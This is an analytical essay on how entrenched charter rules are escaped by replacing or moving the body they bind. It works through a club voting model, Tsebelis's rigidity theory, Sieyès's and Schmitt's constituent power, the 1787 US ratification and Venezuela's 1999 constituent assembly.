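# Escaping entrenched rules by replacing or moving the body they bind

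## Amending a rule and replacing the body it binds

An entrenched rule is one that its charter makes harder to change than ordinary decisions, or forbids anyone to change. The charter may be a country's constitution, a company's certificate of incorporation, a charity's deed or a club's rulebook. Charters usually entrench a rule by requiring a supermajority to change it. Germany's constitution requires two-thirds of both chambers of parliament for an amendment, and Mexico's requires the same plus a majority of the states. Greece also requires two successive parliaments to approve the change, with an election between them. George Tsebelis sets out these variants in *An Institutional Approach to Constitutional Rigidity*. Some constitutions also contain an eternity clause, which forbids any amendment of certain rules. Many constitutions leave most provisions fairly easy to change and give a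 few higher protection, an approach Dixon and Landau describe in *Tiered Constitutional Design*.

Founders entrench rules so that people can rely on them. Tsebelis (2021) says in *Constitutional Rigidity Matters* that everyone must know human rights and the rules of the political game in advance, and that these should stay constant until they are obsolete. In France, where ordinary legislation can change the electoral system, politicians switched from plurality voting to proportional representation in 1985 and back again in 1986. In Slovenia the same change would need a two-thirds majority. Private bodies entrench rules for similar reasons. A donor may give to a charity, or an engineer join a company with a public mission, partly because of a promise that later managers will find inconvenient. Entrenchment has long had critics. Thomas Jefferson wanted frequent changes to the American constitution,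 while James Madison, who prevailed, wanted one that would last.

One way out of an entrenched rule is to amend it through the procedure the charter sets for changes. The other is to replace the body it binds with a new one, or to move assets, staff or legal seat to a body that lacks the rule. A high amendment threshold makes only amendment harder. Landau and Dixon (2015), in *Constraining Constitutional Change*, argue that limits on amendment might even increase the incentive to replace a constitution if replacement has no similar limits. They have in mind leaders who rewrite constitutions to stay in power. Michael Coenen, reviewing their article for Jotwell (2015), concludes that safeguards against amendment alone may channel such efforts into replacement. This can be worse than amendment, because wholesale replacement also puts every other rule in the old charter at risk.

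### Four forms of replacement

Replacement can begin with a new founding act, in which people adopt a new charter on an authority they claim is higher than the old charter's. Countries often do this through a constituent assembly, which voters elect or leaders convene to write a new constitution. The entrenched rule then lapses with the document that contained it, without anyone repealing it.

A merger or a change of legal seat keeps the enterprise running under a different charter. In a merger, the bound body combines with another, and the surviving body's charter governs from then on. In a change of seat, a company registers in another state or country, where a new charter and a different company law apply.

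In a transfer of assets, the money, buildings, patents or business go to a second body without the rule. The old body still exists and must still obey the rule, but it has little left for the rule to apply to.

Staff can resign and take up the same work elsewhere without any decision by the body. This matters most where an organisation's value lies in its people's skills. The law does little to prevent such departures. *Unincorporated Association Governance* (California Law Revision Commission, 2003) proposed default rules for clubs and similar groups under which resignation ends a membership, although the former member still owes any obligations taken on before leaving.

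The Iowa Legislature's *Approval by members* (2026), a statute on nonprofit associations, lists separate matters that need the members' approval: amending the governing principles, disposing of all or substantially all the property, dissolving, and merging. An association's own principles can provide otherwise. A founder who raises only the threshold for amendment therefore leaves the other items at whatever level the general law sets. The list does not include a member's own decision to leave.

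### The easiest route sets the protection

A club of 100 members might require 80 votes to amend its rules but only 51 to dissolve and hand its property to a new club. Suppose one rule keeps the clubhouse open to the public, and 60 members want to close it to the public. They cannot amend the rule, because 21 votes can block an amendment and they have 40 opponents. Instead, they vote to dissolve the club, transfer the clubhouse to a new one without the rule, and otherwise carry on as before. The opponents would have needed 50 votes to stop them.

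The protection that a charter gives a rule equals the difficulty of the easiest route around it. If *n* routes lead to the same result, with difficulties *d*₁ to *d*ₙ, then

protection = min(*d*₁, *d*₂, …, *d*ₙ).

In the club the answer is 51 votes. Raising the amendment threshold from 80 to 95 would leave it at 51.

Tsebelis gives this model a formal basis. He defines the "core" of a constitution as the set of provisions that nobody can change, given the rules and the preferences of those who vote. Suppose seven legislators stand on a line at points 1 to 7, and each prefers outcomes nearer to their own point. If a change needs six votes, any provision between points 2 and 6 is safe. At point 2, for instance, only the five legislators to the right would vote to move it rightwards. If a change needs five votes, only provisions between points 3 and 5 are safe, and if it needs four, only a provision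 at point 4 is. Where a constitution offers alternative procedures, the core contains only the provisions that are safe under all of them. A six-vote amendment clause alongside a four-vote dissolution clause therefore protects no more than a four-vote clause would alone. Tsebelis states as general propositions that adding a requirement never makes change easier and that adding an alternative procedure never makes it harder.

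He also assumes that replacing a constitution is harder than amending it, and that people try it only when amendment has proved inadequate. This will often be true, because winning votes is not the only difficulty. A replacement can take years, bring lawsuits and taxes, cause a body to lose its licence or good name, and force the majority to rebuild rules it liked. But a warning that Tsebelis quotes from the Venice Commission, a European advisory body on constitutional law, suggests that replacement can also be easier. The commission observed in 2010 that an amendment in parliament usually needs a qualified majority, while a referendum usually needs a simple one. A government short of votes in parliament may therefore be tempted to go straight to the electorate.

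The easiest route depends on who is trying to take it. In one of Tsebelis's examples, an amendment needs the legislature's approval and then either a referendum or the president's approval. If the president's views are close enough to the legislators' views, the legislators will always choose the president. Tsebelis's index of rigidity does not reflect this because he calculates it from the text alone. A drafter cannot know who will control the votes in thirty years, and so cannot safely leave a route open just because it looks difficult today.

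A change in the general law can also open a route that nobody planned. If a club's founders don't provide for dissolution, state law decides how the club can dissolve. California once required the consent of every member, which made it hard for defunct groups to wind up their affairs, as the Law Revision Commission noted in 2003. The commission proposed requiring only a majority. Under the current rule, in FindLaw's *California Code, Corporations Code*, a majority of the voting power can dissolve an association whose documents provide no method. The change was meant to make winding up easier, but it also affects a club with an 80% amendment clause and no dissolution clause. Dissolving that club used to be harder than amending its rules and is now easier, although its own rules haven't changed.

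Where the property may go matters as much as the vote. Under the same code (FindLaw's text on the assets of dissolved associations), a dissolved association must distribute property it holds in trust according to the terms of the trust. It distributes the rest as its governing principles direct or, if they give no direction, in equal shares to its current members. In a club whose rules don't cover this, the 60 members could still dissolve the club, but they would receive 60% of the remaining assets and the 40 opponents would receive the other 40%. If the club held its clubhouse in trust, dissolving the club would not free the clubhouse from the trust.

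### Constituent power

For countries, the theory of constituent power supports replacement. It claims that a people can make a new constitution free of any limits in the old one. The idea became central to constitutional thought only after the American and French revolutions. Loughlin's *On Constituent Power* traces it to the Enlightenment assumption that all political authority comes from "the people".

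Its best-known statement is in *What Is the Third Estate?* (1789), by the French clergyman and pamphleteer Emmanuel-Joseph Sieyès. The French crown had called the Estates-General, an assembly of clergy, nobility and commoners, and the orders were quarrelling over a tradition that gave each of them equal weight. Sieyès argued that a nation too large to govern itself directly entrusts part of its power to representatives. A constitution binds the government because these representatives hold power on behalf of others and so cannot alter the terms on which they received it. The nation received its power from nobody, so no such terms bind it. It cannot bind itself either, since a contract with oneself has the same will on both sides, and that will can always release itself. Sieyès wrote that for the nation "any procedure is adequate".

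The argument thus justifies both entrenchment and the escape from it, because ordinary legislators may not change the constitution but the nation may discard it however it likes. In practice, Sieyès wanted citizens to choose extraordinary representatives for a limited time, solely to frame a constitution. He did not want these representatives to sit afterwards in the legislature they had designed. He was far less strict about who could summon such a body. He thought that in an emergency anyone might do it, and that the executive was especially well placed to, a view that would help a president who wants to be rid of a constitution.

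Carl Schmitt, a German jurist of the Weimar Republic who sided with the Nazis after 1933 (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Carl Schmitt*), took the idea further. He saw constituent power as a political will able to decide the whole form of a people's political existence. Verdugo (2023), in *Is it time to abandon the theory of constituent power?*, contrasts him with Sieyès. On Verdugo's reading, Sieyès accepted limits from natural law and held that constituent power gives way to the ordinary institutions once a constitution is in force. Sieyès's pamphlet itself, however, insists that a nation never loses the right to change its mind. Schmitt dropped the limits and held that constituent power always remains "alongside and above the constitution". He also imagined the people as a single body that speaks by acclamation, with the executive interpreting what it wants.

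Schmitt held that every constitution has a core of principles that even the amending power cannot change, as Vinx explains in *Carl Schmitt and the Problem of Constitutional Guardianship*. Combined with his doctrine of constituent power, this means that a constitution's most important principles can never be amended, but the whole constitution can be replaced without restriction. Scholars still dispute whether constituent power is a sound doctrine, but politicians and courts have acted on it.

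### Who can review a replacement

Once a new constitution has replaced an old one, there is no court above it to undo the change. The judges who might have objected held office under the old constitution, and any judges who sit afterwards do so under the new one. Doyle, in *Populist constitutionalism and constituent power* (2019), argues that the theory of constituent power explains how a new constitution can replace its predecessor unlawfully and still acquire lawful authority. Landau and Dixon argue, against those who think legal limits are futile here, that a ruling before the replacement may work as a "speed bump", giving the opposition time to organise. The length of the delay depends on the leader's popularity and the court's standing.

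A company or a charity, by contrast, exists under the law of a state, whose courts outlast any change to the organization's charter. Members or shareholders who think that a merger or a transfer evades a rule may be able to go to a judge who is independent of both the old body and the new one. The 60 members of the club could not justify dissolving it by claiming to be the source of all its authority, because a judge would ask whether the statute and the rulebook allowed the dissolution. Drafters of private charters can therefore hope for outside enforcement that drafters of a constitution cannot count on. But the same state law also creates escape routes, such as the Californian default on dissolution, and a legislature can widen them later.

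The cases fall on both sides of this divide. The constitutional cases are the United States in 1787, Venezuela in 1999, Bolivia, Colombia and Germany. The others concern Delaware companies, the health insurer Blue Cross of California, the clothing retailer J.Crew, and the AI companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection. All are relevant to writing a charter that guards against replacement as well as amendment, including one for a project building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities.

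## The United States, 1787: getting past a rule of unanimity

The Articles of Confederation, the first constitution of the United States, had about the strictest amendment rule possible short of a ban. Article XIII required every state to observe the Articles "inviolably" and declared the union perpetual (Center for the Study of the American Constitution, *The Articles of Confederation, Article XIII*, 2024). Any alteration needed the agreement of Congress and then of every state's legislature. The rule lasted eight years, until the states replaced the Articles through a procedure that did not require unanimity or the approval of Congress or the state legislatures.

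### How single states blocked amendments

Congress sent the Articles to the states in November 1777, and Maryland, the last to adopt them, did so only in February 1781. The Articles gave Congress no power to tax, so it asked the states for money, which they often failed to pay. In February 1781 Congress proposed an amendment allowing it to levy a 5% duty on imports to repay the war debt. Rhode Island blocked it. Congress tried again in April 1783, but New York refused. As the historian John Kaminski recounts in the Heritage Foundation's *The Ratification Clause* (2025), no amendment ever won the approval of all thirteen legislatures.

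Congress itself was also an obstacle. Seven other proposals, including a federal judiciary and exclusive power over foreign trade, failed there in August 1786 during a sectional quarrel over negotiations with Spain about the Mississippi. A lower threshold among the states would have given Congress its import duty but would not have helped these proposals, because they never reached the states.

### From a mandate to revise to a new constitution

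In September 1786 commissioners from five states met at Annapolis to discuss trade and called for a larger convention in Philadelphia. Congress endorsed the idea on 21 February 1787, but only "for the sole and express purpose of revising the Articles of Confederation". Any changes would take effect only after Congress had agreed to them and the states had confirmed them.

The delegates wrote a new constitution instead, and began discussing ratification within days of meeting. The Virginia Plan, which they received on 29 May, would have sent the text to Congress for approval and then to specially elected state conventions. Roger Sherman of Connecticut wanted to follow the procedure in the Articles. James Madison answered that a constitution needed the authority of the people themselves. Others gave practical reasons for using conventions. Rufus King of Massachusetts pointed out that a convention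 had one chamber where most legislatures had two, and that legislatures would be reluctant to approve a loss of their own powers.

On 30 August the delegates debated how many states would have to ratify the constitution. James Wilson of Pennsylvania proposed seven, Sherman at least ten, and Daniel Carroll of Maryland all thirteen. Edmund Randolph of Virginia suggested nine, which was familiar because the Articles required nine states for declaring war, borrowing money and making treaties. The next day every delegation except Maryland's voted against thirteen, and nine won by eight states to three. The delegates also agreed that the constitution would bind only the states that ratified it, and dropped the requirement that Congress approve it. Thomas FitzSimons of Pennsylvania later explained that this spared Congress an act inconsistent with the Articles, the source of its authority.

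The result was Article VII, the last and shortest article of the new text. It differed from Article XIII on every point:

| | Article XIII of the Articles | Article VII of the Constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Congress | Must agree | No approval needed |
| States required | All thirteen | Nine |
| Who decides in each state | The legislature | A convention |
| Effect of one state's refusal | Blocks the change for all | That state stays outside |

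Congress could still have obstructed the plan. Richard Henry Lee of Virginia and Nathan Dane of Massachusetts wanted Congress to tell the states that the convention had broken both the Articles and its mandate. The Federalists, who supported the plan, had a large majority but wanted to hide any sign of opposition. They settled for forwarding the text without approval, and in return Congress struck the debate from its journal. The resolution of 28 September began with the words "Resolved Unanimously", which suggested that Congress had endorsed the plan, though it had not. George Washington wrote to Madison that the apparent unanimity would have its effect, since few people could "peep behind the curtain".

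The state legislatures could also have refused to call conventions, but only Rhode Island's did. In Pennsylvania two opponents stayed away to deny the assembly a quorum, and a crowd dragged them back. Any five states could still have defeated the plan by withholding ratification. The Articles had created no federal court with general authority over the dispute. New Hampshire became the ninth state to ratify on 21 June 1788. The old Congress then scheduled the new government to begin on the first Wednesday of March 1789, according to a Supreme Court decision quoted in Justia's *Article VII of the U.S. Constitution. Ratification*.

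### Rhode Island and North Carolina

Rhode Island held a referendum on the constitution instead. The Federalists boycotted the vote, and the voters overwhelmingly said no, according to UAGC's *The US Constitution*. North Carolina's convention adjourned without ratifying. The new government therefore started with eleven states. North Carolina joined in November 1789 and Rhode Island in May 1790, both after Congress had sent the Bill of Rights to the states.

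The position of the states that had not yet ratified was unclear. Mark Graber, writing in Graber and Rappaport's *Article VII*, points out that under the old Articles they still belonged to "The United States", while under the new constitution only the ratifying states did. The text did not settle whether Congress could treat them as foreign countries. Formally, Rhode Island had kept its right to refuse, since nobody imposed the constitution on it. But the union that the Articles had called perpetual was gone, and Rhode Island could no longer hold the other states to it.

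Graber argues that the nine-state requirement was meant to bring in all thirteen states. Suppose a state likes the old confederation best, membership of the new union second, and isolation least. Under Article XIII it votes no, because its refusal preserves the confederation. Under Article VII, once nine others have ratified, it votes yes, because refusing would leave it isolated. States also had a reason to join early, because they could then help write the first laws and amendments. Amar (2026), in *The Revolution and the Constitution*, likewise describes ratification gaining momentum as bordering states joined. He adds that one main purpose of the Bill of Rights was to win back the two states that had stayed out, so holding out may have gained them something.

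On Graber's account, most state conventions by early 1788 were choosing between joining now and joining later on worse terms. The final unanimity is therefore weak evidence that everyone preferred the new constitution to the old one.

### Madison's defence

Madison answered the charge of illegality in two of the *Federalist* essays, a series of newspaper articles urging ratification. In *Federalist No. 40* (18 January 1788), he argued that Congress had asked for both a revision of the Articles and a government adequate to the union's needs. If no revision could produce such a government, the delegates had to put adequate government first. This is a reasonable defence of the new text's contents, but Madison conceded that the convention had departed from its mandate on ratification. He replied that the convention's powers were only advisory, and that the document had no force until those to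 whom it was addressed approved it. This largely clears the delegates, who could enact nothing, but it does not show that nine states had the right to act on their advice.

In *Federalist No. 43* (23 January 1788), Madison asked how a compact among the states could be replaced without the consent of all of them. One of his answers was that states had already breached it. Many states had adopted the Articles of Confederation by ordinary legislative acts, so he argued that the Articles had no higher standing than a treaty. Under the accepted doctrine on treaties, a breach of any article by one party released the others, who could then declare the whole treaty void. States that complained about the new procedure would have to explain their own many violations.

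The violations were real, but Madison introduced this argument with a "perhaps", and it has two weaknesses. First, the doctrine let the injured parties declare the treaty void, but they never did. They kept using the Congress that the Articles had set up, even to schedule its successor. Second, almost any charter in force for some years has been breached, so if one breach frees everybody, no entrenched rule is secure for long.

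Madison's main answer was necessity. He appealed to self-preservation and held that all political institutions must yield to the safety and happiness of society. In Federalist No. 40 he had called it absurd to let one state decide the fate of twelve, and recalled how a majority in one state, with a sixtieth of the population, had defied all the others. The failure of the two import duties supports his argument, as does Amar's account of a union that could neither pay its veterans nor finance another war. But necessity justifies only what the emergency requires. It is a good reason for dropping unanimity but a weaker one for dispensing with Congress's approval, since Congress was willing to forward the plan and a large majority there favoured it. Arguing from necessity also lets the people who want the change judge whether an emergency exists.

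Madison's remaining argument was the people's right to alter or abolish their government, which the Declaration of Independence had proclaimed in 1776. In great changes, he wrote in Federalist No. 40, "forms ought to give way to substance", and the people's approval would cure earlier irregularities. The Federalists did seek that approval. Amar notes that eight of the thirteen states lowered or removed their usual property qualifications for the vote on the constitution, and that none raised them. In New York every adult free male citizen could take part. Even so, most adults could not vote, including women and enslaved people. Nyberg (2026) argues that the founding lacked democratic consent and that the constitution therefore has no moral authority to bind later generations.

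The argument also leaves open which people hold the right. If the people of each state hold it, Rhode Island's voters exercised it when they rejected the Constitution. A national majority should have been enough if the right belongs to the American people as a whole, but nobody counted votes nationally. Article VII followed the first view by binding only the states that ratified. Sieyès, writing in France a year later, avoided the problem by assuming a single nation.

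### Was it legal?

Most modern scholars think the founders broke the law. Klarman, in *The Founding Revisited* (2011), calls the Philadelphia convention illegal because Article XIII required amendments to come from Congress and be ratified by all thirteen states. Kay writes of a "blatant and conscious illegality". The fullest exchange is between Akhil Amar and his Yale colleague Bruce Ackerman, who wrote with Neal Katyal.

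In a 1994 article Amar took up Madison's argument from breach. He argued that the Articles no longer bound anyone because the states had already violated them, so Americans were free to exercise their natural right to change their government. He still compares the Articles to a treaty that each sovereign state could leave if others failed to observe it. Ackerman and Katyal replied in "Our Unconventional Founding" (1995) that Madison had failed to persuade the other framers of this argument. Ackerman calls the whole enterprise "flagrantly illegal" and, as Monaghan reports in *We the People[s], Original Understanding, and Constitutional Amendment* (1996), thinks it broke several state constitutions too. In Ackerman's account, the Federalists made up for the illegality by winning the cooperation of existing institutions at each stage, until political success had given their plan legitimacy.

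The record supports Ackerman and Katyal. Madison conceded that the Convention had departed from its mandate, and FitzSimons thought that approval of the plan by Congress would be inconsistent with the Articles. If the delegates had believed that the Articles were already void, they would have had no such inconsistency to avoid.

Rakove, in *The Super-Legality of the Constitution* (1999), agrees that the delegates breached the Articles but doubts that "illegal" is the right word, asking who would have charged them and in what court. He also thinks Ackerman overlooks an advance in constitutional thought. Legislatures had approved the Articles, and a later statute normally overrides an earlier one, so a legislature could arguably depart from the Articles whenever it liked. Massachusetts had found a remedy by 1780, when a special convention drafted the state's constitution and the towns voted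 on it. A text approved this way could stand above ordinary legislation. Rakove concludes that using conventions was both expedient and principled. This explains why the delegates bypassed the legislatures, but not why they abandoned unanimity, since they could have asked for conventions in all thirteen states.

Both sides have an interest in how the precedent is read, because it bears on their arguments about later constitutional change. Ackerman draws on the founding to defend later constitutional changes made outside the amendment procedure. Amar has argued that a simple national majority could still amend the constitution outside that procedure, a claim Monaghan calls historically groundless.

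### What the framers put in place of unanimity

The new amendment rule, Article V, was easier to satisfy than unanimity. Amendments can be proposed by two-thirds of both houses of Congress, or by a convention called at the request of two-thirds of the states, and three-quarters of the states must then ratify them. With thirteen states, ratification required ten, one more than the constitution itself had needed for adoption. No amendment can take away a state's equal vote in the Senate without that state's consent. The framers included no procedure for replacing the constitution as a whole.

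The Constitution also had no clause on leaving the union, though the Federalists insisted that no state could leave. In July 1788 Alexander Hamilton read New York's convention a letter from Madison saying that ratification had to be "in toto and forever". Eleven southern states still tried to leave in 1860–61, often by having a convention repeal the state's ratification, and it took a civil war to stop them.

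### A replacement that worked

Many people regard the replacement of 1787 as one of the most successful in history. Amar calls the country's first decades under the new constitution a "smashing success" apart from slavery, with regular elections, mostly peaceful transfers of power and eleven new states within fifty years. Slavery is an enormous exception, and the constitution gave slaveholding states extra seats in the House of Representatives and extra weight in choosing presidents. The country's later success also does not prove that the states had to escape the unanimity rule in this way, since nobody can know what a reformed confederation would have achieved.

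The case is still a serious objection to closing the replacement route completely. If Article XIII had also prevented replacement, Rhode Island could have preserved a government that could not pay its debts. The harm would have come from the unanimity rule, which left no workable way to correct the charter. If drafters make replacement as hard as amendment, they therefore need an amendment threshold that people can reach. The 1787 procedure also had safeguards that a charter could require of any replacement: separate elections, nine months of public debate before the ninth ratification, and no obligation on states that refused.

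## Venezuela, 1999: a constituent assembly the constitution did not provide for

Unlike Americans considering the Philadelphia plan in 1787, Venezuelans in 1999 had a court that could rule on replacing their constitution, and citizens asked it to do so before the process began. The Supreme Court of Justice allowed the first step, then tried for three months to limit what could follow. By the end of the year, a constituent assembly had suspended most of Congress's work, written a new constitution and replaced the court.

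### What the 1961 constitution allowed

Hugo Chávez, a former lieutenant colonel who had led a failed coup in 1992, won the presidency on 6 December 1998 with 56% of the vote. His main promise was a constituent assembly, which the 1961 constitution did not mention. Hernández Camargo (2001), in *¿Hacia un nuevo concepto de poder constituyente?*, describes that constitution's two procedures for changing its text. An amendment, under Article 245, was for minor changes and went to the state legislatures for approval. A "general reform", under Article 246, was for fundamental changes and needed a majority of those voting in a referendum.

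Both procedures also needed the votes of both houses of Congress, as the constitutional lawyer Allan Brewer-Carías points out in *The 1999 Venezuelan Constitution Making Process as an Instrument*. Voters had elected a new Congress in November 1998, a month before the presidential election, and Chávez's allies were a minority in it. Brewer-Carías writes in *La configuración judicial del proceso constituyente en Venezuela de 1999* that the parties leading the majority were unwilling to take on constitutional change. Two earlier attempts at general reform, in 1992 and 1994–95, had lapsed in Congress after the first debates.

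The drafters of the 1961 constitution had also tried to prevent anyone from bypassing its rules by replacing it. Under Article 250, the constitution would stay in force even if someone repealed it by means it did not provide for. Every citizen had a duty to help restore it, courts were to try those responsible for its overthrow, and Congress could confiscate their property. Pace (1999), in *Muerte de una Constitución*, concludes that the article made a peaceful replacement outside the constitution's procedures just as illegal as a violent one.

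Chávez relied on an ordinary statute, the electoral law, whose Article 181 provided for referendums to consult voters on "decisions of special national importance". A referendum could be called by two-thirds of Congress, by 10% of registered voters, or by the president together with his cabinet. A president therefore needed no agreement from outside his own government. The general reform procedure already included a referendum, so a vote in Congress was the only step Chávez would avoid by using the electoral law.

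### The decisions of 19 January

By the end of 1998 most of the political class had accepted that there would be a constituent assembly, and the main dispute was about how to call it. Brewer-Carías and others held that Congress and the voters first had to reform the constitution to create one. Chávez held that a referendum was enough. Two groups asked the Supreme Court to interpret the law, one in October and one in December. Its Political-Administrative Chamber answered both on 19 January 1999, two weeks before Chávez took office.

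The chamber presented the question as a dilemma. If a constitution could control its own transformation, democracy would become "a mere rhetorical declaration". If the people could always change the constitution as they wished, its supremacy would be "corrosively affected". The main ruling, written by Justice Humberto La Roche, then took three steps:

1. Article 4 of the constitution placed sovereignty in the people, "who exercise it, by suffrage, through the organs of public power". The judges conceded that the traditional reading allowed only representative government. But they reasoned that people who delegate a power do not use it up, so Venezuelans could still act directly on matters they had not expressly delegated.
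2. Article 50 said that the constitution's list of rights was not complete. The judges found that taking part in a referendum was one of the unlisted rights.
3. The revision procedures and Article 250 restricted only the "constituted powers", meaning established authorities such as Congress. They could not restrict the people's original constituent power, which was unlimited by nature.

The chamber concluded that a referendum under Article 181 could cover any nationally important decision that the electoral law did not exclude, including whether to call a constituent assembly.

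Each step has a serious weakness. The first fails the judges' own test, as Brewer-Carías and Hernández Camargo argue, because the people had expressly delegated constitutional change through Articles 245 and 246. Pace objects to the second step because Article 50 protected personal liberties, much like the Ninth Amendment to the United States constitution, and had nothing to do with remaking institutions. The third step did the most damage because it left Article 250 without effect. Hernández Camargo replies that Article 246 can hardly have been addressed to Congress alone, since it required the people's approval in a referendum. Pace's more basic objection is that the judges treated constituent power both as above all law and as granted by Article 4. These claims conflict, because no article can grant a power that stands above all law, and the rest of the constitution can limit a power that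 one of its articles grants.

The chamber had held that the government could consult the voters, but it did not say plainly whether a yes vote would be enough to create an assembly. In the companion ruling, Justice Héctor Paradisi wrote that the result would be decisive in leading the "competent organs" to design a way of calling an assembly, or else to begin by amending or reforming the constitution to include one. The court had thus endorsed both positions in the dispute. Hernández Camargo points out that no organ could take the first option, since the constitution gave none the power to regulate a constituent assembly.

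The rulings also did not address what an assembly could do once it sat, or whether the old constitution would bind it. La Roche had written at length about an original and unlimited power, but he attributed it to the people. Hernández Camargo infers, though the ruling does not state it, that the people's representatives could not have this power, because voters elect them for a particular task and they remain agents. Chávez's supporters inferred the opposite. They reasoned that because the people's power was unlimited and the people would elect the assembly, the assembly's power would be unlimited too.

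Accounts differ on why the judges ruled as they did. Brewer-Carías says that Chávez, then president-elect, threatened the court and put public pressure on it. Pace doubts that the judges favoured Chávez. Congress had elected them, and in April the full court publicly demanded that he end his "disrespectful and hostile" attitude. In Pace's view, the correct answer was that any new constitution had to go through Article 246, without a constituent assembly. Neither camp wanted that answer, and the judges probably feared losing their standing if they gave it. They could have feared both Chávez and the loss of standing, and both fears would help to explain why the ruling avoided the main question.

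### The court tries to set limits

On 2 February Chávez took his oath of office on what he called "this moribund constitution", and the same day he signed a decree for the referendum. The first question asked voters whether to convene an assembly to transform the state and create a new legal order. The second asked whether to let the president set the rules for electing it.

Opponents went back to the Supreme Court. It refused to review the decree, which it considered only a request to the National Electoral Council, but agreed to review the council's resolution calling the vote. On 18 March it annulled the second question. The judges said the electoral law provided for consulting the voters, whereas this question would have been a plebiscite assigning a task to one man. They also held that the 1961 constitution would stay in force while the assembly worked.

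Chávez had by then published proposed rules for the assembly. One of them described it as an "original power that embodies popular sovereignty", and the electoral council copied that rule into the text for the referendum. On 13 April, twelve days before the vote, the court struck out the phrase and ordered a version requiring the assembly to respect the values of Venezuela's republican history, its treaties, human rights and democratic guarantees.

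The referendum took place on 25 April. According to Pace, 92% voted yes to the first question and 86% to the second, which now asked voters to approve the published rules. But 62% of the electorate did not vote, so only about a third of registered voters voted for an assembly. The rules set no minimum turnout and required only that yes votes outnumber no votes.

In June the court held that the rules had "supreme validity" because the people had approved them. This gave the rules' limits on the assembly the highest standing available, and the claim to original power had been cut from the text the voters approved. But the limits were a list of broad values. They did not explicitly forbid the assembly to dismiss judges or suspend Congress, and the only remedy for a breach was another ruling from the same court.

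### How 65% of the votes won 95% of the seats

Voters elected the assembly on 25 July, on a turnout of 47%. Chávez's coalition, the Polo Patriótico, won 125 of the 131 seats with 65% of the vote, according to Caracas Chronicles' *The Long Journey of the 1999 Constitution* (2019). Other candidates won six seats with 22.1% of the vote. Hernández Camargo counts 120 seats for the coalition and lists the three indigenous members separately. Casal Hernández's *The Constitutional Chamber and the Erosion of Democracy in Venezuela* (2020) puts the coalition's vote at about 60%. On any of these figures, the coalition's share of the seats was much larger than its share of the vote.

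The 1961 constitution required proportional representation, under which a party's seats roughly match its votes, but Casal Hernández says that the 1999 rules for electing the assembly deliberately set this aside. Voters chose individual candidates by name, and those with the most votes won. According to ConstitutionNet's *Constitutional history*, 104 members came from 24 regional constituencies, 24 from a single national constituency, and three from indigenous communities.

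In a constituency with several seats, this kind of rule can give every seat to the largest group. Suppose a state has five seats and each voter can mark five names. If 60 of 100 voters mark the same five government candidates, each gets 60 votes and no opposition candidate can get more than 40, so the government side wins all five seats with 60% of the vote.

Each voter could mark at most ten names for the 24 national seats, so a single list of ten could not fill them all. Chávez got around this apparent protection for minorities by backing 20 candidates and dividing them into two lists of ten, one for the eastern states and one for the western. If 65 of 100 voters split evenly between two such lists, each of the 20 candidates gets about 32 votes, enough to beat an opposition candidate with 22. The opposition won four national seats, the number that Chávez had left uncontested.

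Proportional representation alone would not have stopped Chávez. With 65% of the vote, his coalition would have had about 85 of the 131 seats, and the assembly took its decisions by a simple majority of members present. A two-thirds rule would have required 88 votes if everyone attended. The coalition would have needed a few votes from outside only if both safeguards had been in place.

### The assembly, Congress and the judges

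The assembly convened on 3 August and adopted its statute at its first working session, on 8 August. Article 1 gave it "the attributions of the original power", restoring the claim that the court had struck out in April. The assembly could limit or end the activities of any public authority, and all public authorities had to obey it. The 1961 constitution would remain in force only where it did not conflict with the assembly's acts. Brewer-Carías, who sat in the assembly as an independent, submitted a detailed objection, but the coalition had enough votes to ignore it.

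The assembly confirmed Chávez as president and declared a national emergency. It then created a judicial emergency commission of nine people, four of them assembly members, with the power to remove judges. On 23 August the Supreme Court voted eight to six to let one of its own judges serve on the commission. The majority repeated the court's earlier doctrine on the limits of the process and said their decision was independent of any defects in the assembly's decree.

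Cecilia Sosa, the court's president, dissented. She wrote that the court was declaring its submission to the rule of law while in reality submitting to the assembly. She also pointed out that voters would be able to accept or reject the new constitution in a referendum but would never vote on the decrees of the assembly, which claimed to speak for them. She resigned soon afterwards.

On 25 August the assembly suspended the sessions of both houses of Congress, leaving only a standing committee and some joint committees at work, with functions the assembly defined. It also suspended the state legislatures, and the next day it postponed the municipal elections. By then the judges who might have heard a challenge were subject to the emergency commission. In October the Supreme Court upheld the assembly's actions and called the assembly a "supra-constitutional power", according to ConstitutionNet.

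### The December referendum and the transitional decree

The assembly had up to six months to write a constitution, but Chávez wanted one in three. Twenty commissions produced almost 800 draft articles, and another commission had two weeks to combine them. The full assembly gave the text a second reading in three sessions and approved it on 17 November. In the referendum on 15 December, 71.78% voted yes and 56% of the electorate abstained, according to LATINNO's *Referendum to Approve the Draft Constitution of 1999*. Again, slightly less than a third of registered voters had approved.

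In the two weeks between the referendum and the publication of the constitution on 30 December, the assembly issued a decree on the transition from the old constitutional order to the new. Under it, the assembly appointed every judge of the new Supreme Tribunal, the members of the electoral council and the heads of other public bodies. Casal Hernández writes that the judges were appointed "literally overnight", without an open call for candidates or any serious check on their qualifications. The constitution that voters had just approved contained a transparent procedure for choosing judges, and its transitional provisions did not authorise the decree or these appointments.

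The assembly's excuse was that the new constitution was not yet in force because the Official Gazette had not printed it. The assembly had already put itself above the old constitution in August, so for two weeks it treated neither text as binding, even though voters had approved the new constitution and the old one was still unrepealed.

These appointments were supposed to be provisional, but in December 2000 the new legislature confirmed most of the judges who had gone along with the government and replaced some who had shown independence. It did so through a special law that again bypassed the constitutional procedure.

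### Critics and defenders

Brewer-Carías accepts that the process began democratically, whereas most of Venezuela's earlier constitutions began with a coup, a revolution or a war. In his view, the assembly later carried out a coup by taking powers that neither the 1961 constitution nor the April referendum had given it. He blames the Supreme Court for making this possible and calls its January decision the first page of the judiciary's own death sentence. His political objection is that the country needed an agreement among all its main groups, but Chávez used the assembly to let one group take over the state.

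Brewer-Carías took part in the assembly, was on the losing side of most of its votes, and then campaigned against the new constitution, so his account is not neutral. But the assembly's own statute and decrees bear out his main charge.

The best argument for the assembly is that the ordinary route to reform was blocked. The combined vote share of the two traditional governing parties, Acción Democrática and COPEI, fell from about 93% in 1988 to 36% in the congressional election of November 1998 and 11% in the presidential election a month later. Much of the public wanted to break the parties' hold on the state, but the 1961 constitution let parties in Congress veto any reform that would do so. Hernández Camargo argues that reforming the constitution first would have caused only some delay. This assumes that Congress would have agreed, and its record in the 1990s gives little reason to think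 so. Chávez's problem was somewhat like the one Rhode Island had posed for the other American states.

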